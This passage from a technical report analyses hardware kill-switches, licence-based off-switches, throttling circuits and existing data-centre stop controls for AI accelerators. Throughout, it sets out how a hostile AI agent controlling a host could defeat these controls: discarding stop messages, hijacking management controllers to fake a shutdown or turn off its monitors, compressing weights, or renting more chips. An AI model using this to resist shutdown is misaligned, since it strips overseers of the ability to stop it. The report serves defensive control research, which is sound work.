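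Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because this is faster. Anyone who broke into a single recipient could read that sender's data or forge its messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding an occasional signature that only the real sender can produce, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the eavesdropping.

The parties to an agreement may also distrust whoever made the Guarantee Processor. They could use three processors from different manufacturers and act only on decisions that at least two of them share. A single processor with a hidden flaw could not then keep a forbidden job running or stop a permitted one.

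### Sealing the chip and destroying it

An owner with a soldering iron could try to route data around the Interlock, so Petrie and Aarne propose sealing it and the accelerator inside an enclosure that detects intrusion. A fine conductor runs through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through a wall. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes.

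When the sensors detect an attack, the enclosure permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Charged capacitors send a surge of voltage through critical parts of the chip.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes for good, switch into a pattern that prevents the chip from working.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys part of the chip.

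The capacitors are the easiest to add to existing hardware. Antifuses have to be designed into the chip, and Petrie and Aarne call the nanothermite experimental.

All three need stored energy to act, and the sensors need a battery to keep working while the accelerator is unplugged. A flat battery could leave the enclosure unprotected without anyone noticing, much as a drained battery disabled part of Deepwater Horizon's dead-man's switch.

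A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. It derives a secret key from small physical irregularities in the enclosure's walls, so breaking a wall destroys the key. This makes the design fail-safe in effect, provided the accelerator needs something that only this key can decrypt, such as its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. However, an attacker who obtains the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee, can revive every chip with a broken enclosure. Generating a PUF key may also take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond.

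A false trip is far more serious here than with the relay, because nobody can reset a burnt chip. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure misfires once in 1,000 years on average, the operator will lose about 100 accelerators a year.

Sealing a whole rack in one enclosure is simpler than sealing each chip, but staff then can't replace a broken part without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If they caused 300 interruptions, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about nine such faults a year at the same rate. Not all of them would require a repair, but a rack that has to stay shut for years would need spare accelerators inside.

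The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vent holes with metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop that passes heat through the enclosure wall.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they don't know what each break would cost. That cost matters because an attacker would have to break each enclosure separately. At $10,000 per enclosure, unlocking 10,000 individually sealed accelerators would cost $100 million.

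A government that helped design the enclosure could leave a subtle weakness in it, such as sensitivity to one kind of laser, and exploit that weakness years later.

### Keeping the rules up to date

FlexHEG's rules can change after the chips are in use if enough of the agreed parties sign the new version. An owner who disliked the new rules could refuse to install them, so Petrie and Aarne propose a dead-man's switch. The accelerator regularly needs a new licence, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

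If the Guarantee Processor measures a licence in clock cycles instead of real time, an owner can also leave accelerators idle and save the unused permission for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to make this harder.

Owners will worry that the licensing parties could shut them down entirely. One answer is a minimum level of performance that no update can take away. But if that minimum is generous, the switch hardly limits anyone, and if the code that guarantees the minimum has a security flaw, the licensing parties can't fix the flaw without the owner's help.

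### Petrie's embedded off-switches

An enclosure puts most of the protection in one wall, whereas Petrie spreads it across the accelerator itself, in the thousands of small circuits described earlier, which he calls security blocks. Each block renews its own usage allowance in three steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, the body that decides who may use the chip.
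2. If the authoriser approves, it produces a licence by signing the nonce with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.

When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work, such as sending data packets left or right.

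The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would unlock it. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, because the old licence carries a different number.

That protection would fail if a nonce matched one from an earlier licence. With 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. Petrie estimates that authorisers might issue 36 trillion licences in five years, which would make the chance of a match about 10⁻²⁵. However, his inputs of 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day give about 3.65 trillion. The error is harmless, since the correct figure makes a match ten times less likely. His estimate would be about right with 10,000 blocks per chip, a number he uses elsewhere.

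A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger. If an attacker could force a block to keep producing the same nonce, one licence would last forever. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead of a random number generator. The counter needs about 2,000 one-way memory bits for five years of daily licences.

### What thousands of blocks cost, and what they buy

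The signature circuit contains almost all of a block's transistors. Petrie cites a compact design with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight". Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that resisting physical attacks takes extra circuitry. An attacker can learn about a circuit's secrets from its power use or disrupt its calculations by briefly changing the voltage, and Petrie's budget leaves little room for defences against either. The objection seems right, but it does not rule out the design, because 10,000 blocks with four times as many transistors each would still take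 up only 2 percent of the chip.

In return, the attacker's task becomes much harder. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the logic around it 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of disabling 1,000 blocks without a mistake is about 37 percent, but for 10,000 blocks it is about 1 in 22,000. Petrie sees this as reversing the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

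The calculation assumes that each block must be defeated separately. A logical flaw shared by 10,000 identical blocks could let an attacker defeat them all at once, just as a shared fault can disable every channel of an industrial safety system. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

The version without cryptography shows how hard it is to estimate security on paper. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce selects 50 of them, which a valid licence must contain. After about 100 monthly licences, the owner may have seen half of the secret bits, and would then know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest. Petrie estimates that this would take roughly 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

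An attacker could probably do better if the block issues a new nonce after each failed guess. The attacker has a 50% chance of already knowing each bit and, if not, a 50% chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting each bit right is 0.75. The average chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Nonces that mostly require bits the attacker has already seen raise this average. If it takes one second to generate each nonce and another to check the licence, an attacker would need about six weeks on average to unlock a block. Petrie proposes these blocks only as a supplement to the main kind, but the example is a good reason to let outsiders attack a design before anyone relies on it.

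Each of the thousands of blocks can also fail. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and one failure spoils the chip's calculations, 10,000 blocks would ruin about 1 percent of chips. Petrie answers that designers already manage this risk for the many other circuits on a chip. That is true, but most of those circuits aren't designed to stop the chip from working.

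Somebody might also tamper with the design before manufacture. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. If 1 percent of chips had an altered circuit, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If every chip had the altered circuit, examining one would be enough, but the auditors would still have to recognise a few suspicious transistors among billions.

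Another limitation is that the allowance counts operations, not hours. An owner who has lost the authoriser's approval can run a chip at a tenth of its normal speed and make a three-day allowance last a month. The total work stays the same, so the extra time matters mainly if the model can do harm with little computing.

### An off-switch in firmware

Because new chips take years to design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) earlier proposed putting the same kind of switch into firmware, which could be installed on chips that owners had already bought. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six months, with deployment possible within a year.

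In this version, each licence is for one chip and has a licence number and a limit on clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, then checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and records the new number. It counts down the cycles as it runs, and at zero it stops and checks for another licence.

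If the owner can restore the chip's record of used licences to an earlier state, the same licence works again. Petrie proposes storing the record in eFuses, which cannot be changed back, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit and a chip has 100 to spare, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

An owner could also stockpile licences in case the regulator later refuses to issue more. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. Embedded off-switches make stockpiling harder, because each licence works with only one nonce and the chip loses its allowance when the power goes off.

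The firmware switch is also much easier to attack physically, because the attacker has to defeat only one check instead of thousands. Accelerators such as the H100 check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware when they start. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which somebody replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of that check, so that the chip accepts the replacement.

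A simpler way to avoid the control is not to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty, or of permission to buy more chips. Those are good incentives for a large cloud company, but not for a smuggler, who has no warranty.

The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents locks of this kind as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and it does not claim they would be perfectly secure. By that standard, a firmware lock could be worthwhile even if many people broke it. If half of all smuggled chips stopped working, each working one would cost a smuggler twice as much.

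### Stolen keys, lost keys and network outages

The security of a licensing system depends on the authoriser's private key as well as on the blocks' resistance to attack. Petrie proposes keeping keys in tamper-resistant devices and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. As with Guillotine's administrators, requiring more parties makes misuse less likely but makes it more likely that a legitimate licence cannot be issued.

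Suppose five parties each hold a share of the key, and each has a 1 percent chance of having it stolen and a 1 percent chance of losing it. If a licence needs all five shares, theft is almost impossible, but there is a 4.9 percent chance that somebody loses a share and every chip eventually stops. If one share is enough, the two risks are reversed. If any three shares are enough, each risk is about 1 in 100,000. Backups reduce the chance of losing a share but increase the chance that it is stolen.

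The same rule determines who can order a stop. If a licence needs signatures from three of the five parties, any three can shut down every chip by refusing to sign, or keep every chip running over the objections of the other two. Choosing which governments or companies should hold the shares is as much a political question as a technical one.

Recovering from a key theft would be difficult because Petrie builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it. The authoriser therefore can't replace a stolen key on chips already in use. He suggests limiting the damage by giving each batch of chips its own key. That would help, but each new key would presumably require changing part of the pattern that the factory prints on the chips.

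Network outages are easier to deal with. If each licence lasts three days and the owner renews it every day, a chip can keep running at full speed through a two-day outage. For longer outages, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the nonces and licences on storage devices. A chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes of nonces at a time, so 100,000 chips would produce 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

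Owners of data centres with no internet connection may still object to sending anything out. Nonces are random numbers, which look the same as encrypted data, so a compromised chip could hide stolen information in them.

### How far away these switches are

Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware control on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Built-in off-switches, including Petrie's blocks and flexHEG's tamper response, are on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated either design or tested it against physical attacks as of April 2026. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give another state the power to turn off their chips.

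Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. But a design on paper is so far from a tested chip that somewhat different ratings wouldn't change the situation in practice.

Ansari also argues that, against companies and well-funded criminals, breaking a switch only has to cost more than obeying the rules. Governments can probably break individual chips, but not thousands of them economically, so Ansari would settle for ensuring that their tampering leaves evidence. That standard is reasonable for checking compliance with a treaty but weak for a kill-switch, because evidence found at the next inspection doesn't stop a model that is already running.

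Even a proven design would take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, which, counting from April 2026, means between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four years to get the changes into all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. They had hoped flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for any version built into the accelerator.

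Ansari worries that this may be too slow. Governments can require changes to AI chips largely because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and Ansari roughly estimates that this leverage could fade between 2032 and 2036.

The older chips won't disappear in the meantime, either. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the world's stock of NVIDIA computing power grows 2.3 times a year. If every new chip had an off-switch from some date onward, the chips without one would make up about 11 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. Their share would shrink only because the total had grown about 26-fold, and the older chips would still provide almost as much computing power as on the first day. That might be too little to train the most advanced model of the time, but running a finished model takes far less.

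## Circuit and simulator tests of on-chip switches

In April 2026, Ansari described enforcement built into AI hardware as "largely theoretical". That month, two Princeton undergraduates finished theses that went a step beyond paper designs. Forzani wrote a kill-switch in the code that engineers use to describe circuits, and built it into two open GPU designs. In *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), Malek designed a circuit that slows a GPU by restricting its memory. Both students also worked on Ma and Forzani's throttling study, which simulated four such restrictions on a model of NVIDIA's A100.

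### Stopping a GPU with a 64-byte message

Hardware description code specifies what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Engineers can run it in a simulator, load it onto a reprogrammable chip, or convert it into a layout for manufacturing, so it is much closer to a real switch than a diagram is. But the two GPUs Forzani used, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, are far simpler than the ones in AI data centres.

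The switch is a small module inside the GPU, and a trusted monitor outside the GPU decides when to use it. A stop works like this:

1. The monitor encrypts a short message with a secret key that the module also holds. The message includes a counter value and a check value, and is 64 bytes long in total.
2. The message enters the GPU's memory like any other data.
3. The module watches the wires that carry data from the GPU's caches to its memory, and picks up the message as it passes.
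4. The module works out the check value for itself. If the two values match and the counter is higher than in any earlier message, the module disables or slows the GPU's computing circuits.

The module is not visible to the operating system or the AI model. It has no settings they could change and no driver they could remove.

An attacker without the key can't practically produce a valid check value, but could record a genuine message and resend it. The counter prevents this. It is especially important because the switch is a toggle, so each valid message normally reverses its state. Without the counter, an attacker could restart the GPU by resending a recorded stop message.

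A toggle also makes it unsafe to resend a message. If the monitor can't confirm that the first message arrived, sending a second might turn the GPU back on. Separate "stop" and "run" messages would be safer.

In tests on both designs, the module accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and toggled correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be about a microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani says the module takes up less than one millionth of a GPU's area. On an H100, with 80 billion transistors, that would be at most about 80,000 transistors, or roughly two of Petrie's security blocks.

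An attacker who can edit circuits would have to disable only one module in Forzani's switch, though, whereas Petrie would use thousands of blocks. The secret key is also a weakness, because anyone who extracts it from one chip can forge messages for any others that share it. Petrie's main design keeps no secret on the chip. Forzani's switch is therefore better suited to stopping a misbehaving model in a guarded building than to disabling a stolen chip.

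Even in a guarded building, an ordinary server relies on the host's software to put the message into the GPU's memory, and a hostile agent may control that software. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but a statistical test could detect them, and the program that decoded them ran differently from normal inference. An agent in control of the host could look for either sign and discard the message.

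### Message-to-stop and licence-to-run

Blocking the message defeats Forzani's switch because the switch is energise-to-trip, meaning the GPU keeps running unless the message arrives. Petrie's blocks instead stop the chip when licences no longer arrive.

| Event | Message-to-stop (Forzani) | Licence-to-run (Petrie) |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm goes off | Stops about a microsecond after the message arrives | Runs until its allowance is used up, which may take days |
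| Somebody blocks the messages | Keeps running | Stops when the allowance is used up |
| The network fails by accident | Keeps running, and the monitor may be unable to stop it | Stops if the failure outlasts the allowance |
| Somebody steals the key | The thief can stop or restart the chip | The thief can keep the chip running |
| Every copy of the key outside the chip is lost | Nobody can stop the chip this way | The chip stops for good |

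Shorter licences would let a licensing system respond faster, but with thousands of blocks per chip they would require a very large number of signatures. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, daily renewal requires about 12,000 signatures a second, and renewal every five seconds would require 200 million. At that interval, a network fault lasting a few seconds could also stop every chip.

It would take fewer resources to reverse the logic of Forzani's module, so that the GPU runs only while it receives a new valid message every second. For 100,000 chips, this would mean sending 6.4 megabytes a second in total, which is very little for a data centre. An agent that blocked the messages would shut down its own GPU, and the monitor could stop the GPU by sending nothing. The operator would have to either accept more false shutdowns or allow a few missed messages, in which case a stop would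 take several seconds. The shared secret key would still be a weakness.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) goes further and requires a separate approval for each job an accelerator performs. El-Hadedy tested the design on a real FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The chip combined an ordinary processor with a small accelerator that multiplied matrices for a language model.

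Normally, the processor starts a job by writing 12 values to the accelerator. They specify where to find the inputs and the model's weights, where to put the result and how large the matrices are. The last value starts the job. The accelerator can't check whether anybody approved these values. In El-Hadedy's design, a separate board encrypts all 12 values and a sequence number as one message. A gate between the processor and the accelerator blocks the job until it has checked the whole message. If the message is genuine and its sequence number is newer than any previous one, the gate marks the approval as used and writes the values itself.

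The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs in the tests and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. A mathematical proof also covers every possible input to the part of the circuit that releases jobs. Each approval added about ten microseconds, or about 2 milliseconds per pass through the language model, which takes 210 jobs. That delay may be tolerable on a small chip, but many jobs on a data-centre GPU last only microseconds, so the same delay could take up most of the running time there.

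The gate could work as a kill-switch, though El-Hadedy doesn't present it as one. If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would finish its current job and start no others. An agent couldn't get around this by blocking messages or replaying old ones.

Compromised software might get around the gate by resetting it, which erases the gate's key and its record of used approvals. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure the chip. The approval specifies where the accelerator reads its data but not what the data must be, so compromised software could put another model's weights in the approved place and the gate would still release the job.

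### Four ways to slow a GPU

How well each of Ma and Forzani's restrictions works depends on whether the language model is reading a prompt or writing its answer. While reading, a phase called prefill, the model processes many words together, and the GPU does a great deal of arithmetic on data it uses repeatedly. While writing, a phase called decode, the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step takes less arithmetic, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

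The study tried ten restrictions and selected four. Three affect the L2 cache, on-chip memory that all the GPU's cores share and that is faster than the GPU's main memory. The fourth affects the smaller "shared memory" inside each core.

- **L2 size.** The circuit stops new data from entering 14 of the 16 places where each item could go. Prefill then has to fetch the same data from main memory again and again. Decode reuses little data from this cache, so it hardly slows.
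- **L2 latency.** A buffer holds each request to the cache for extra clock cycles. Decode has little else to do while it waits, but prefill can get on with other calculations.
- **L2 bandwidth.** A limiter spaces out the cache's replies.
- **Shared-memory ports.** Each core's shared memory has 32 sections that can normally respond in the same cycle. The circuit lets only four respond.

These are the results with each resource cut to one-eighth, or with eight times the normal delay in the case of latency.

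| Control | Drop in prefill speed | Drop in decode speed | Time to settle | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 cycles | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | no figure | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 cycles | 0 |

All four controls together would need about 26,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit, plus some simpler logic. This is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The idea of restricting shared memory came from Malek, whose thesis also includes the circuit in hardware description code.

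Each control switches on within about a cycle, but the GPU takes longer to settle at its new speed. The L2 size control is slowest, at 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed parts of the cache remains usable until the program moves on to other data. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz. This appears to be a slip, since 80,000 cycles at that speed take about 57 microseconds, which is better for their design. The other two measured controls settle in 5 microseconds or less.

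These delays hardly matter compared with the time it takes to notice a problem. Kimpson's detector for hidden training took a median of three seconds to raise an alarm, whereas checking a stop message would add one microsecond and waiting for the GPU to slow down would add another 57 microseconds.

### Choosing the right control

An operator who chose the wrong control could leave a model running at most of its normal speed. Suppose an agent searching software for flaws spends 90 seconds reading code and 10 seconds writing about it. The L2 latency control would lengthen the writing to 50 seconds but the reading only to about 93. The task would take 143 seconds instead of 100, so the agent would work at about 70 percent of its normal speed.

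The best control also depends on how busy the server is. Servers often combine requests from many users, and a large enough batch of decode work behaves like prefill. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, latency worked best on small batches and the other three controls worked best on large ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. A switch would therefore have to measure the load or use several controls at once.

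Most pairs of controls slowed the GPU less than multiplying their separate effects would predict (a quarter of full speed for two controls that each halve it), because the GPU was already waiting on one bottleneck when it reached the other. A few pairs slowed it more than predicted. During prefill, for example, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect.

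Another option is to lower a clock speed. Running the network that connects the parts of the chip at one-eighth of its normal clock speed cut prefill speed by 87 percent and decode speed by 59 percent. This might be the easiest control to add because GPUs already have circuits that adjust clock speeds to save power. Ma and Forzani did not pursue it because it would also slow other programs on the GPU.

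### Between the simulator and a real chip

Nobody has manufactured a chip with these four controls. The simulator is a cycle-by-cycle model of the A100, and Ma and Forzani used a real A100 only to see how the programs normally use it. They expect the approach to work on newer GPUs because these also rely on shared caches and memory. That seems likely, although they acknowledge that the size of each effect may change.

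They also simulated only the main operations of three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and added up the times, rather than simulating a whole model from start to finish. One of these operations, attention, retrieves information from the earlier text. During decode, the latency control slowed attention much less than the other operations. This made little difference in their tests, where attention was a small part of the work and the earlier text was at most 4,096 tokens long. Agents often work with much longer texts, so attention may take up more of their time and the control may slow them less.

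The most important missing test is against an opponent who tries to work around the restriction. Ma and Forzani argue that a model couldn't recover much speed by rewriting its code, since the programs they used already adapt well to limited resources. This is plausible, but those programs were designed for a normal GPU. Someone who knew about the restriction might do better, for example by storing the model's weights in half as many bits so that the GPU had less data to move. This might make the model's answers slightly worse, but it could recover much of the lost speed.

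Ma and Forzani reply that being forced to use a simpler model is a reduction in capability. That is fair if the simpler model is much weaker, but compressed models can perform almost as well as the originals, so an operator would have to test how much capability the restriction removed.

An agent could also make up for slower chips by using more of them. If each chip runs at a fifth of its normal speed, five can do the work of one at full speed, provided the work divides easily. Throttling one server would therefore do little to slow an agent that could rent others.

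### Throttling or stopping

Ma and Forzani's main argument for throttling is that alarms are uncertain. Suppose an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real. The cluster does $10,000 of useful work an hour, and a real attack at full speed would do $500,000 of damage an hour. If damage and useful work both fall in proportion to speed, the expected cost of an hour is:

- $25,000 if the cluster keeps running, all of it from the possible attack
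- $12,600 if it slows to a fifth of its speed, of which $7,600 is lost work and $5,000 is damage
- $9,500 if it stops, all of it lost work.

Stopping is cheapest. If the chance of a real attack were only 1 percent, doing nothing would be cheapest at $5,000, followed by throttling at $8,920 and stopping at $9,900. Throttling comes second in both cases because, when both costs are proportional to speed, an intermediate speed can never be cheaper than both extremes. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a good enough reason to throttle.

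Throttling has a further advantage if stopping destroys work. In the 5 percent case, suppose a false alarm that stops the cluster also loses $20,000 worth of unsaved calculations. The expected cost of stopping then rises to $28,500, and throttling becomes the cheapest option.

But a halt that preserves memory would avoid most of that loss, as Guillotine's pause is meant to. The fairest comparison is therefore between throttling and pausing, and it is much closer. A paused server may lose its connections to users or to other machines in the same job, while a slowed one may keep them. A slowed model also continues to act, so investigators can watch what it is trying to do. This is useful if its next action is probably harmless, but letting it continue would be reckless if it might delete a database.

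Throttling is also quick enough for an operator to use for very short periods. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitoring circuit, implemented for an FPGA, that checks whether a small image-recognition network is behaving normally. The circuit produces a result in two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second, but it wrongly flagged 1.03 percent of 8,000 normal runs. At 1,000 runs a second, that would be about ten false alarms a second, which would make an automatic shutdown unworkable. Slowing the chip to a fifth of its speed for one millisecond after each alarm would reduce its output by less than 1 percent. A millisecond is too short for a person to investigate, but it might be enough for another automatic check.

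Another argument for throttling is that it spares other programs on the same GPU. Ma and Forzani tested six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, and the three L2 controls slowed them far less than they slowed the language model. So did the shared-memory control, except on a physics simulation that also depends on shared memory. Turning off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything. This argument doesn't apply if the GPU runs only the suspect model.

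A shutdown can also be selective. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre. They want officials to settle several questions before ordering a shutdown, including which of the measures that would halt the incident is the least disruptive. Throttling is less disruptive than a power cut, but a model slowed to a fifth of its speed is still running.

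Ma and Forzani treat a model's capability as a combination of output quality and speed, and they expect risk to rise with both. They measured how much the controls reduce speed, but not how much the controls reduce risk. The two reductions may be closely related when a model is racing against human defenders. For example, if the defenders need an hour to repair a flaw, a fivefold slowdown would make a 30-minute attack take two and a half hours, and the attack would fail.

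The link between an agent's speed and the harm it can do is much weaker when the harm takes only a few words. Researchers could measure this link by having the same agent attempt a set of simulated attacks at full speed and at one-fifth speed, against defenders who respond in real time, and comparing its success rates.

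## Stop controls in AI servers and data centres today

Nobody sells an accelerator with the throttling circuits or security blocks described so far. An operator would have to stop a model today with controls that engineers built for overheating, electrical faults and maintenance. Any of these controls could be the actuator of a kill-switch, but several have weaknesses that matter only if the system resists being shut down.

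The table lists them from the chip outward. The arrangements vary between sites, and the times are rough.

| Control | Who or what operates it | What it affects | Speed | Can software on the host reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-temperature shutdown | The chip's own heat | One accelerator | Fast, once the chip is hot enough | Not normally |
| Power brake | The power supply or server board | Slows one or more accelerators | Well under a second | Not directly, but it may depend on the board's firmware |
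| Power cap | An administrator | Slows one or more accelerators | About a second | Yes |
| Reset line | The server board, often the host too | One accelerator | Well under a second | Often |
| Management controller (BMC) | Anyone with a management login | One server or tray | Seconds | Sometimes |
| Switched rack power unit | Anyone with a management login | Chosen outlets in a rack | Seconds | Only through the management network |
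| Network port shutdown | Network staff | Communication, but not computing | Seconds | Only through the management network |
| Circuit breaker | Electrical staff, by hand or remotely | A rack, a row or more | A fraction of a second | Not if it has no network connection |
| Emergency power-off button | Anyone who can reach it | A whole room | About a second | No |

### Slowing or stopping one accelerator

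NVIDIA's H100 already shuts itself down if it overheats. According to the product brief for one version of the card (NVIDIA, 2022), software slows the chip when it reaches its temperature limit. If the chip gets two degrees Celsius hotter, hardware halves the clock speed, and after another three degrees, hardware shuts the chip down.

This trip responds to heat, not to an operator's command. Someone could trigger it by turning off the cooling, but that would be slow and might not work. A chip produces less heat at half its clock speed, so it could settle just below the shutdown temperature and continue computing.

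The power brake is more promising because the signal comes from outside the accelerator. It normally slows the chip immediately when the power supply has a problem. Dell's support note *PowerEdge XE8640 med H100* describes some customers' H100s running slowly because the brake was stuck on. The log listed the brake as active although the chips weren't overheating. After the firmware of the server and its management controller was updated, the brake released and each GPU could draw about 700 watts again.

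That was a false trip, and the fix suggests that the brake depends partly on the board's firmware. An attacker who could rewrite the firmware might be able to release the brake. Software on the host can also read the log, so an agent with access to it could find out that somebody was slowing it down.

Power caps are already widely used. Operators set them through NVIDIA's management software, and NERSC, a supercomputing centre, lets its users set a power cap but not the clock speed, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). The H100 card described in NVIDIA's brief accepts a cap between 200 and 350 watts, so even the lowest setting allows 57 percent of full power.

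A power cap also has no effect on a chip already drawing less than the limit. This is a particular problem while a model is writing its answer, because the GPU is often waiting for data. If a GPU draws 190 watts while writing, a 200-watt cap won't slow it. An agent with administrator rights on the host could also raise the cap.

A reset line returns a chip to its starting state, which ends the calculation at once. But the host can then load the model again, as it does after a crash. To keep the chip stopped, the board has to hold the line in its reset state and ignore the host's requests to release it.

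The H100's power connector could provide another way to prevent a restart. Two of its wires signal how much power the supply can deliver. If both are disconnected, the card defaults to a 150-watt limit, which is too low for it to boot. A switch that disconnected both wires would therefore have fail-safe polarity, but NVIDIA describes the check only as a condition for starting, not as a way to stop a running card. A kill-switch could use the check as a latch to keep the card off after something else had cut the power.

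### Controls for a server or a rack

Most operators would use the baseboard management controller (BMC) first, because it can switch off a server from anywhere on the management network. It usually offers both an orderly and a forced shutdown. An orderly shutdown sends the host's operating system a request to save its work and stop, which a hostile agent in control of the host could ignore. A forced shutdown cuts the server's main power without relying on the operating system. A script that uses the orderly shutdown by default may therefore work in every drill but fail when a hostile agent controls the host.

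A BMC is also a computer that runs its own software, and researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in the controllers of several manufacturers, including some that bypass the login. On many servers, the host can send commands to the BMC through a local connection, without using the management network. An agent that took over the controller could block a stop command or falsely report that the server was off. It could also switch off other servers, including the ones that monitor it. A data centre may have thousands of identical controllers, so one flaw could affect all of them.

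Even without an attacker, an operator who sends thousands of separate stop commands will miss some GPUs. Suppose a site has 10,000 trays with four GPUs each, and 1 percent of the tray controllers don't respond because of faults or wrong passwords. The operator will stop 39,600 GPUs and leave 400 running, which may be enough to run a trained model. Opening a single breaker that feeds a whole row is less selective, but the operator doesn't need an inventory of what is on the row.

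Switched rack power units, which are power strips with remotely controlled outlets, cut the supply from outside the server. They don't depend on the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), but staff often operate both through the same management network, so a network fault or a stolen login could disable both. Servers commonly have two power supplies plugged into separate units, so the operator has to cut power to both supplies to stop the server.

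Network staff can disconnect a server by shutting down its port on the network switch. This cuts off an agent quickly and is easy to reverse, but the GPUs keep running. A server may have several network cards and a separate management connection, so the operator needs an accurate list of its ports. If the immediate worry is an attack on somebody else's computers, it is reasonable to cut the main connection first and the power later.

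Some breakers have an undervoltage release, which is fail-safe like the relay imagined earlier, while others have a shunt trip like the one at Salem. If someone cuts the control wire, one breaker may therefore trip while another that looks the same from the front stays closed.

The emergency power-off button exists mainly to protect people from electric shock and firefighters from live equipment. It opens the room's main breakers, and in many rooms it also stops the cooling. Because the button must be easy to reach, it is easy to press by mistake, so many data centres fit an inexpensive cover over it. The cover helps prevent accidental presses but does not stop an intruder or a confused employee. Software can interfere with this button less than with any other stop control, but remote staff may have no way to press it when nobody is on site at night.

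### Why the cut must come after the batteries

Electricity typically enters a data centre from the grid and passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the racks. When the grid fails, batteries in the UPS supply power for a few minutes while diesel or gas generators start.

Opening the breaker where the grid supply enters the building sets off this same sequence, and the model keeps running. The UPS responds to a deliberate cut just as it would to a storm outage. Running a 120-kilowatt rack for five minutes takes only 10 kilowatt-hours of battery energy, and after that the generators can run for as long as they have fuel.

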